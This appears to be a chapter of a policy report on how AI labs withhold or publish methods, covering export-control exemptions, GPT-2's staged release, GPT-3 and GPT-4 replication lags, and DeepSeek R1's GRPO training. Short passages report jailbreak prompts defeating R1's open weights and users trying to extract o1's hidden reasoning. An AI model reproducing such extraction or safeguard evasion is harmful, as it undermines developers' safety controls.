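Two older exclusions in the Commerce Department's rules still affect what an AI laboratory can share. The first covers published information, meaning unclassified technology or software that the public can obtain and pass on freely, such as a journal article, an open conference talk or a file on a public website. The second covers fundamental research. It follows NSDD-189's approach but can also apply to research at a company.

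The exclusion for fundamental research covers technology that researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. If a laboratory publishes the principle behind a discovery but withholds the recipe, the recipe is still subject to export controls even though the paper is not.

This makes little difference to most AI research, because ordinary training methods are not on the Commerce Department's control list and need no licence for most countries. It would matter much more if the department added a dangerous method to the list. A laboratory might then need a licence to share the method with a foreign safety researcher, or even with some of its own staff, unless it published the method first.

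### China's draft list

China proposed broader controls on 16 October 2026. A draft from the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it.

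The ministries would ban some exports outright, including tools that use AI to generate and alter malicious code. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that the ban would extend to large models trained on what China classes as "core data". Other technologies would need a licence. According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a large model would need one if it met any of these conditions:

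- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the American rule
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are mostly weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world
- its developer trained it on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data.

Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The case helps to explain why the draft focuses on transfers of ownership and licences. The ministry also gave safety reasons in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), warning that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that the technology could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious organisations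 obtained it.

The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Selling access to a model through an app, website or programming interface does not count as exporting it. Xie and Huang (2026) report in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* that installing a restricted model abroad does count, though a company that runs it on its own foreign cloud can receive an automatic licence.

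### Publishing as a way out of control

Rong's examples show how much the exemption could matter. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max all have more than 2 trillion parameters. Only ERNIE faces the new restrictions, because Baidu has kept it closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller but ranks among the top ten, so it would also need a licence if DeepSeek had not published its weights.

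A Chinese company that wants foreign customers to run its model on their own machines therefore has a reason to publish it. The company would still need a licence, because releasing a listed technology counts as an export, but the ministry promises to approve open-source releases automatically, almost as soon as the company files. According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Neither company immediately confirmed this.

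The incentive to publish weights is probably weak for a company that makes its money by selling access to its model. It can serve foreign customers without exporting the weights, and publishing them would let competitors offer the same model. Chinese companies already had commercial reasons to publish before the draft appeared. Export rules are therefore unlikely to persuade many companies to open a model they wanted to keep closed, but they may persuade some that were undecided.

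The effect on safety could be worse. A laboratory that publishes a dangerous recipe for everybody to read escapes the controls, while one that keeps the recipe secret remains subject to them and may find it difficult to share it with vetted researchers abroad. This penalises the more cautious laboratory and particularly discourages the limited sharing that a disclosure ladder depends on.

There are still good reasons to exempt public information. Controlling it burdens people who obey the controls without keeping the information from anyone else, as happened with the secrecy order on Fiat and Shamir's invention. The exemption also lets scientists discuss published work without asking permission. But an export law with this exemption cannot by itself stop a laboratory from publishing a design that the law could stop it from selling to a foreign buyer.

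China's draft could partly close that gap by requiring registration before a company releases a listed technology. If the ministry also granted automatic licences for open-source releases of banned technologies, the ban would have very little effect. If it refused, the rule would work as compulsory prepublication review, which the NSA wanted in 1980 and did not get. AsiaOne reports that by July Chinese officials had already discussed tighter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies, including restrictions on foreign access to the companies' unreleased models.

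## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4: what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, chose what to withhold about its early language models, as no law required it to keep them secret. It withheld more as the models improved. In 2019 it published the method behind GPT-2 but held back the largest version for nine months. In 2020 it published most of the method behind GPT-3 but kept the weights private. In 2023 it described what GPT-4 could do but disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model.

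### The staged release of GPT-2

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by predicting one word after another. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had rated well. GPT-2 could often continue a given opening for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

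OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), releasing a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam. Shevlane notes in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers routinely share their software and expect others to do so, which helps to explain why the decision caused an argument.

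OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 to itself for long. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". In May it turned the experiment into a staged release:

| 2019 | Largest version released | What else OpenAI did |
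|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions with selected partners, and published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released a program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

The partners studied the risks before OpenAI released the full model to the public. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies,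 including white supremacy and jihadism.

OpenAI's detection program caught about 95 per cent of the full GPT-2 model's output, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated that a practical detector might need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no sign that anyone had written the software to do it. It admitted it could not know about every threat.

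### Two attempts to copy it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to rebuild the full GPT-2 model in the spring of 2019. He had never used a transformer before. According to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, while Google supplied most of the computing power free through a research programme. In June he announced that he would release his copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

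Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and Leahy's model 109. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In his *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but lacked some details of its training, and that the differences in his settings mattered a great deal. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. The omissions from OpenAI's paper therefore slowed him down, though he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

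Leahy decided not to release it, and explained why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not convinced him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy still thought GPT-2 was fairly harmless, and accepted that withholding the model was mostly symbolic. But he had come to believe that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

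Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. In August 2019, they and their colleagues announced a full-size copy of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2* and published its weights. Neither student had worked on language models before. They collected web pages linked from Reddit, guessed how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They argued that secrecy was pointless because so many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text.

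The Brown students started from the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest version, but they published code and settings that gave the students much of what OpenAI had withheld, and OpenAI could do little to prevent this.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody published a full-size copy until the Brown students released theirs, so restraint by other developers seems to have kept GPT-2 from the public at least as much as technical difficulty did. The Brown model was available for more than two months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in that time, so holding back the full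 model probably prevented little harm.

### Marketing or rehearsal

Many people in the press and on Twitter called the episode a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of a gradual release but doubted that GPT-2 deserved the fanfare. The computer scientist John Thickstun argues more bluntly in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* that when OpenAI announces that its AI is dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful.

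Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied to Etzioni that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. On this view GPT-2 was useful practice because little would go wrong if OpenAI had misjudged the risk. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision more directly, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

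The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be sincerely worried and also benefit from saying so. It is easier to judge whether the rehearsal worked. Lawfare reports that the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs limited its release to the size of models already public, and that Hugging Face, which hosts and develops language models, also adopted a staged approach. Leahy's decision is further evidence that OpenAI's example influenced people who disagreed with it about GPT-2.

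This influence did not last with Leahy, who went on to co-found EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that builds open models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* called attempts to limit access infeasible and dismissed them as "security through obscurity". That phrase fits badly because GPT-2, unlike a cipher, was not protecting a secret. The objection that limits were infeasible was much stronger, at least for a model that students could rebuild.

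Clark became more cautious about forecasts of harm. In his essay *GPT2, Five Years On*, quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, he compares such forecasts to financial trading, where someone may be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He also writes that he is increasingly at odds with proposals such as licences for AI developers, which rest on very confident predictions of risk. He still supports another recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor how AI systems spread and improve. By 2024 the smallest GPT-2 could be trained from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

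### GPT-3 and the nine models that followed

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's May 2020 paper described the network's design, the training process and the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. The company did not publish the training code or the weights. From June it sold access to the model instead.

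Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, examined what happened next. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted around 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every word), learned by predicting text, and took at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train.

Nine such models appeared before anyone successfully set out to copy GPT-3 itself. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's study, lists them:

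- **Britain and the United States:** Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, LaMDA-PT and PaLM from Google, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA.
- **Elsewhere:** HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver, Jurassic-1-Jumbo from AI21 Labs, and Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan from the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until December 2021. During that year, OpenAI's lead looked longer to the public than it was.

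None of the nine developers made its weights widely available. Meta did so in May 2022 with OPT-175B, though researchers had to apply for them. OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, and Cottier dates it to 23 months after the original. It was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. That summer an international project called BigScience released BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. EleutherAI had also set out to copy GPT-3 but got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters.

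By then a copy cost far less than the original. Cottier's estimates, with the ranges in which he is 90 per cent confident, are:

| | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

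Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. To train large models, Meta also had open-source software that did not exist when OpenAI built GPT-3.

### What held the copies back

Cottier concludes that computing power was the main obstacle, followed by finding people who knew how to train models of this size. He estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Data was cheap by comparison, and the necessary ideas were mostly public.

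The details that OpenAI published saved its imitators some money and time. Knowing all the hyperparameters would save about 8 per cent of the computing needed for a replication, and EleutherAI probably finished a month earlier because it could copy GPT-3's. OpenAI also withheld its code, which Cottier thinks delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more staff and experience, by only two weeks.

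DeepMind and Google needed none of this help, since they already had the engineers, data and chips. But until they saw OpenAI's results, they had not fully appreciated how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve as developers make them larger. Knowing that such a model worked was the valuable part for these rivals, and withholding the weights did nothing to protect that knowledge.

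Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up the copying of GPT-3, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. Most of the excitement came when customers began posting GPT-3's answers on Twitter, rather than when the paper appeared. Selling access to the model let OpenAI keep its weights secret, but also advertised what it could do.

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper or the earlier scaling research behind it, another developer would have taken six months to build an equally capable model or discover the scaling laws. His 90 per cent range is 1 to 18 months. He separately estimates that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with the same range.

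The evidence for these figures is thin. Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected is based on extrapolating the growth in training computation and asking one researcher. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, before the paper came out, and that GPT-3 only "did add an organizational push". Cottier warns that many of his conclusions rest on intuition and a small set of cases. But his highest figure is far below the six years that outsiders took to reach GCHQ's idea of public-key cryptography. Several well-funded companies were already close to GPT-3, whereas almost nobody outside government was working on Ellis's problem in 1970.

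Cottier believes OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, partly to postpone wide access to a model like it. A senior employee described the wait as nerve-racking because a competitor might have published first.

### GPT-4 and the missing recipe

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave the model's scores on many tests, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored in the top 10 per cent of candidates. The report disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, and that OpenAI had refined it with RLHF and predicted some of its performance from much smaller training runs. It omitted the model's size, further details of its design and training method, and the hardware, computing power and data used to train it.

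The report attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying how much each reason counted. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* the next day that competition mattered more for the time being, though he expected safety to matter more later. Months earlier, Cottier had put a 70 per cent probability on the leading developers becoming more secretive, citing commercial advantage among his reasons. OpenAI also planned to show further details to outside advisers, who would help it weigh secrecy against the scientific value of openness. That is close to the limited sharing on a disclosure ladder, but OpenAI chose the advisers.

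Outsiders therefore knew that a model this capable could be built, and they could pay to test it. In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests that Google reported. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, also at about GPT-4's level, in March 2024, and Meta published the weights of a comparable model, Llama 3.1 405B, that July. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it was ahead of Google for about 16 months, but Google needed only nine months to catch up after OpenAI announced GPT-4.

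Some information may have leaked in the meantime. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's size, design and training costs, which OpenAI did not confirm. Former employees could also take knowledge with them. Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the GPT-2 release, had left to help found Anthropic in 2021. That was too early for them to know how GPT-4 was built, but they knew how OpenAI had built its predecessors.

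### Which omissions made a difference

| Announced | Main parts withheld | First rival model of similar ability | First similar model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Largest weights, code and data | Within 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights and code | 7 months | About 2 years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Weights and nearly all of the recipe | 9 months | 16 months |

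Withholding the details of how GPT-4 was built had no obvious effect on how long the strongest rivals took to catch up. They matched GPT-4 in nine months, compared with the seven they took to pass GPT-3, when they had most of the details. This comparison is weak because GPT-4 was a much larger undertaking than GPT-3, and because ChatGPT's success after November 2022 led companies to spend far more on language models, which should have made them faster. Secrecy might have added several months that the extra spending cancelled out. Three releases are too few to separate these effects.

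There is better evidence that withholding weights slowed weaker groups. Cottier found no publicly known model like GPT-3 that a university, a very small company or an independent group had built alone in the two years after GPT-3. Yet he estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could have run such a model on their own equipment if they had the weights. OpenAI also withheld GPT-2's weights, but that failed within six months because retraining the model took only $50,000 of donated computing. Withholding weights seems to protect a model for about as long as it is too expensive to retrain, and the cost of the final training run for a model like GPT-3 fell about sevenfold in two years.

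OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights but sold access to the model, so people could still use it. Cottier estimated that a customer could generate 150 million words for about $4,000, while someone running BLOOM independently would spend $240 on computing. A spammer could have afforded either, so the important difference was that OpenAI could monitor how its customers used the model and cut them off, which nobody could do to a person who had downloaded BLOOM.

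## Reasoning models, a hidden method matched in months

On 12 September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in a long passage of text before it answers. OpenAI published the general idea behind o1 but withheld the method, an approach that closely resembles what some researchers now propose for dangerous AI designs. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched o1 in mathematics and published its own method.

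OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's reasoning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The company published two charts showing that o1's scores on a mathematics exam rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training, and also as it let the model reason for longer. The charts did not give the amounts of computing power, so readers could see only the trend.

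OpenAI kept o1's weights and training details private. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the unedited text for signs of trouble. When some users tried to make o1 reveal its raw reasoning, OpenAI sent them warnings.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, offered a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after the announcement of o1. On 20 January 2025 it released the full model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper on the method. OpenAI's lead was probably much longer than the four months between the announcement and R1's release. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a project called Q* that could solve some school mathematics, and Q* is widely believed to be a forerunner of o1.

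### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had been through pre-training only, and gave it questions with answers that a computer could check. There were about 26,000 mathematics problems, along with programming, science and logic questions. The training repeats these steps:

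1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same question, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests. (A second reward encourages the model to mark where its reasoning starts and ends.)
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
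4. Training adjusts the weights so that the better solutions become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each solution a score called its advantage:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model has to find the remainder when 5<sup>6</sup> is divided by 23, and it writes only four solutions. The right answer is 8.

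| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right solution scores 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73. Training then adjusts the model to increase the average of ρ<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub>, where ρ<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the adjusted model writes solution i, divided by the probability before the adjustment. Before any adjustment, every ρ is 1 and the average is 0. If an adjustment makes the right solution 10 per cent more likely and each wrong one 2 per cent less likely, the average rises to about 0.05. The full formula limits how much any one solution can contribute, and subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from an earlier copy of itself.

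If all the solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. This may be why DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on its main mathematics test.

Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. The older method can work nearly as well, but in DeepSeek's test it did much worse until the researchers changed one setting from its usual value of 0.95 to 1. A laboratory that keeps its recipe secret withholds small details like this one.

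Without being shown how to reason, the model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches during training. After about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps, it started using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered something.

DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the improved model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning made R1 more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers.

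### What the method achieved

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question paper for strong high-school students. During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 paper rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Guo and colleagues also tested R1 on the 2025 paper, which appeared after they had released the model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
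| GPT-4o (OpenAI, without reasoning training) | 9.3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (same base model as R1) | 39.2% | 22% |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2% | 80% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 75% |

R1 was therefore about level with o1 in mathematics, and slightly behind on the questions it could not have seen. It was further behind on some other tests, including a code-editing test on which it scored 53 per cent and o1 scored 62.

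The reinforcement learning and its data cost about $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, much of the experimentation, and the base model. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the base model's final training run. Still, a company that already had a strong base model could add o1-like reasoning for a small fraction of that model's cost.

DeepSeek spread the capability much further by publishing its work than by succeeding itself. Within days, students at the University of California, Berkeley, had used the method to teach a small model to solve number puzzles, for less than $30 of computing. The downloadable version of R1 also lacked the filter that DeepSeek used on its own service. When DeepSeek tested the unfiltered model with prompts designed to defeat its safety training, 86 per cent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 12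 per cent for o1.

### Why four months was enough

OpenAI's announcement showed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and would keep improving with more computing power. This must have encouraged rivals to spend more on the approach. But the announcement left out the method, and several plausible methods failed. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of a solution separately, but found it hard to define a step or decide whether one was correct. It also tried searching systematically through possible solutions, as game-playing programs do, but was hindered by the enormous number of ways to continue a text. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one of these methods.

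Much of what did work had already been published. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. Another group had trained a model on its own solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. DeepSeek had published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi k1.5, which used similar training and had a similar AIME score. Two companies are unlikely to have produced such similar results in the same week unless any skilled team with a strong base model could have found the idea.

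OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, largely accepted this explanation, writing that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas that we did". His statement is fairly strong evidence, since OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying otherwise.

It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek owed to the announcement and how much to the literature. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba released in August 2024. They do not make clear whether they ran the experiment before o1 appeared or later, with a model that predated it. If they ran it before, DeepSeek was already pursuing the right method, and the announcement mostly gave it a reason to work faster.

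### The distillation dispute

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek's success was also partly due to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In late January 2025 it told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of this, but it did not publish the evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

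In a later version of its paper, DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately including such text in the last phase of pre-training.

The base model's knowledge stopped in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, so it could hardly have picked up o1's reasoning by accident. Deliberate copying would have been difficult too, because OpenAI showed customers only summaries of that reasoning. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B also supports DeepSeek, because that model was released before o1 and could not have been trained on its text. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME to 22 per cent, whereas Alibaba's instruction-trained version scored 8 per cent.

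Distillation from OpenAI's outputs may well have improved DeepSeek's base model, and nobody outside DeepSeek can rule out that it also helped with the later stages of R1. But most of R1-Zero's improvement came during reinforcement learning, which was guided by known answers. Distillation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly.

Distillation can still be a very effective way round a withheld recipe. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1, with no reinforcement learning at all:

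- A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek applied more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to a base model of the same size, it reached only 47 per cent.
- A model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, reached 28.9 per cent, three times GPT-4o's score.

A group that can read a strong model's reasoning thus has little need for the method that produced it. This suggests that the reasoning OpenAI hid in o1 was valuable, perhaps more valuable than the training details. Hiding it is imperfect protection, because a customer can ask a model to reconstruct its reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had done this with Anthropic's model Claude, and that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Guo and colleagues write, however,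 that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Tighter rules on methods

The leading American laboratories were already publishing less about their methods when R1 appeared. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. The Information reported that Meta, long the most open of the large American companies, also added another review that year for papers from its research laboratory.

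These rules seem mainly commercial. A six-month embargo is longer than DeepSeek took to match o1, but it protects a method only if the company's products don't reveal the idea first. Google let users read the raw reasoning of its Gemini models until May 2025, when it replaced the reasoning with summaries, which removed an easy source for distillation.

In August 2025, eleven months after o1, OpenAI became somewhat more open. It released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. By then, R1's reasoning had been public for seven months. OpenAI still did not publish the training data or the details of the method.

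### A curve without a method

In November 2026 OpenAI published a more striking result and again withheld the method. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki expressed it as the logarithm of perplexity, the measure researchers had used to compare copies of GPT-2. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

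METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Outsiders could therefore see that something had changed, but they could not tell what it was.

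AI systems may now be speeding up the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, so when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. The change may also be partly an artefact, because OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code and changed how they divide text into units. A description of the training would settle much of this, but it would also show rivals how to copy it.

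Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them because he wants laboratories to agree on limits to pretraining loss, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that laboratories rarely share such data and warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows that this omission is serious. GPT-4o and o3, the successor to o1, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

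Rivals learned from the o1 charts which technique to scale up. The loss curve doesn't reveal a technique, so it should help imitators less. But it shows that large improvements in pre-training are still possible, which some researchers had doubted, and that could be very useful to a company deciding how to use its chips. It is too early to know whether any rival has changed its plans.

### How far behind the followers are

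Researchers usually measure a lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's current score. On the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 that August and GPT-5.4 Pro scored nearly 159 in March 2026. A model that scored 150 in March 2026 would have been seven months behind.

Published estimates of the lag vary with the method and the period:

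- In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at about three months.
- In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months for open models.
- In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

All three come from before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, so the gap may be wider now. They also compare only released models, while OpenAI's loss data includes an internal model that is ahead of anything it sells. DeepMind similarly kept Gopher to itself for a year. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, was among the ten most capable models in October 2026.

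DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 that closed models were improving faster than open ones, widening the gap between them. It attributed its model's narrower knowledge of the world to the use of less computing power in training.

The length of a company's lag behind the leader can't show whether a shortage of computing or the leader's secrecy causes it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company with half the leader's computing and all its methods would therefore reach the leader's present level about eight months late, or sooner if it bought more chips. A company with equal computing but methods eight months out of date would be just as far behind.

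Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the improvement came from post-training and reasoning. DeepSeek had published a cheap recipe for that kind of improvement, which helps explain how companies with fewer chips kept up in 2025. The gains of 2026 owe more to pre-training, which is expensive, and the new methods behind them are secret. Chinese companies are short of both the chips and the methods, so they will probably find these gains harder to match.

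A rival with plenty of chips is a better test of secrecy. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning, but that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so it had some version of the method within six months of o1. If nostalgebraist is right that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic needed most of another year to make the method work as well at scale. Others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI systems that help write its code, and the company may have had other priorities in 2024. But the delay is consistent with secrecy having protected the large-scale recipe for much longer than the basic method.

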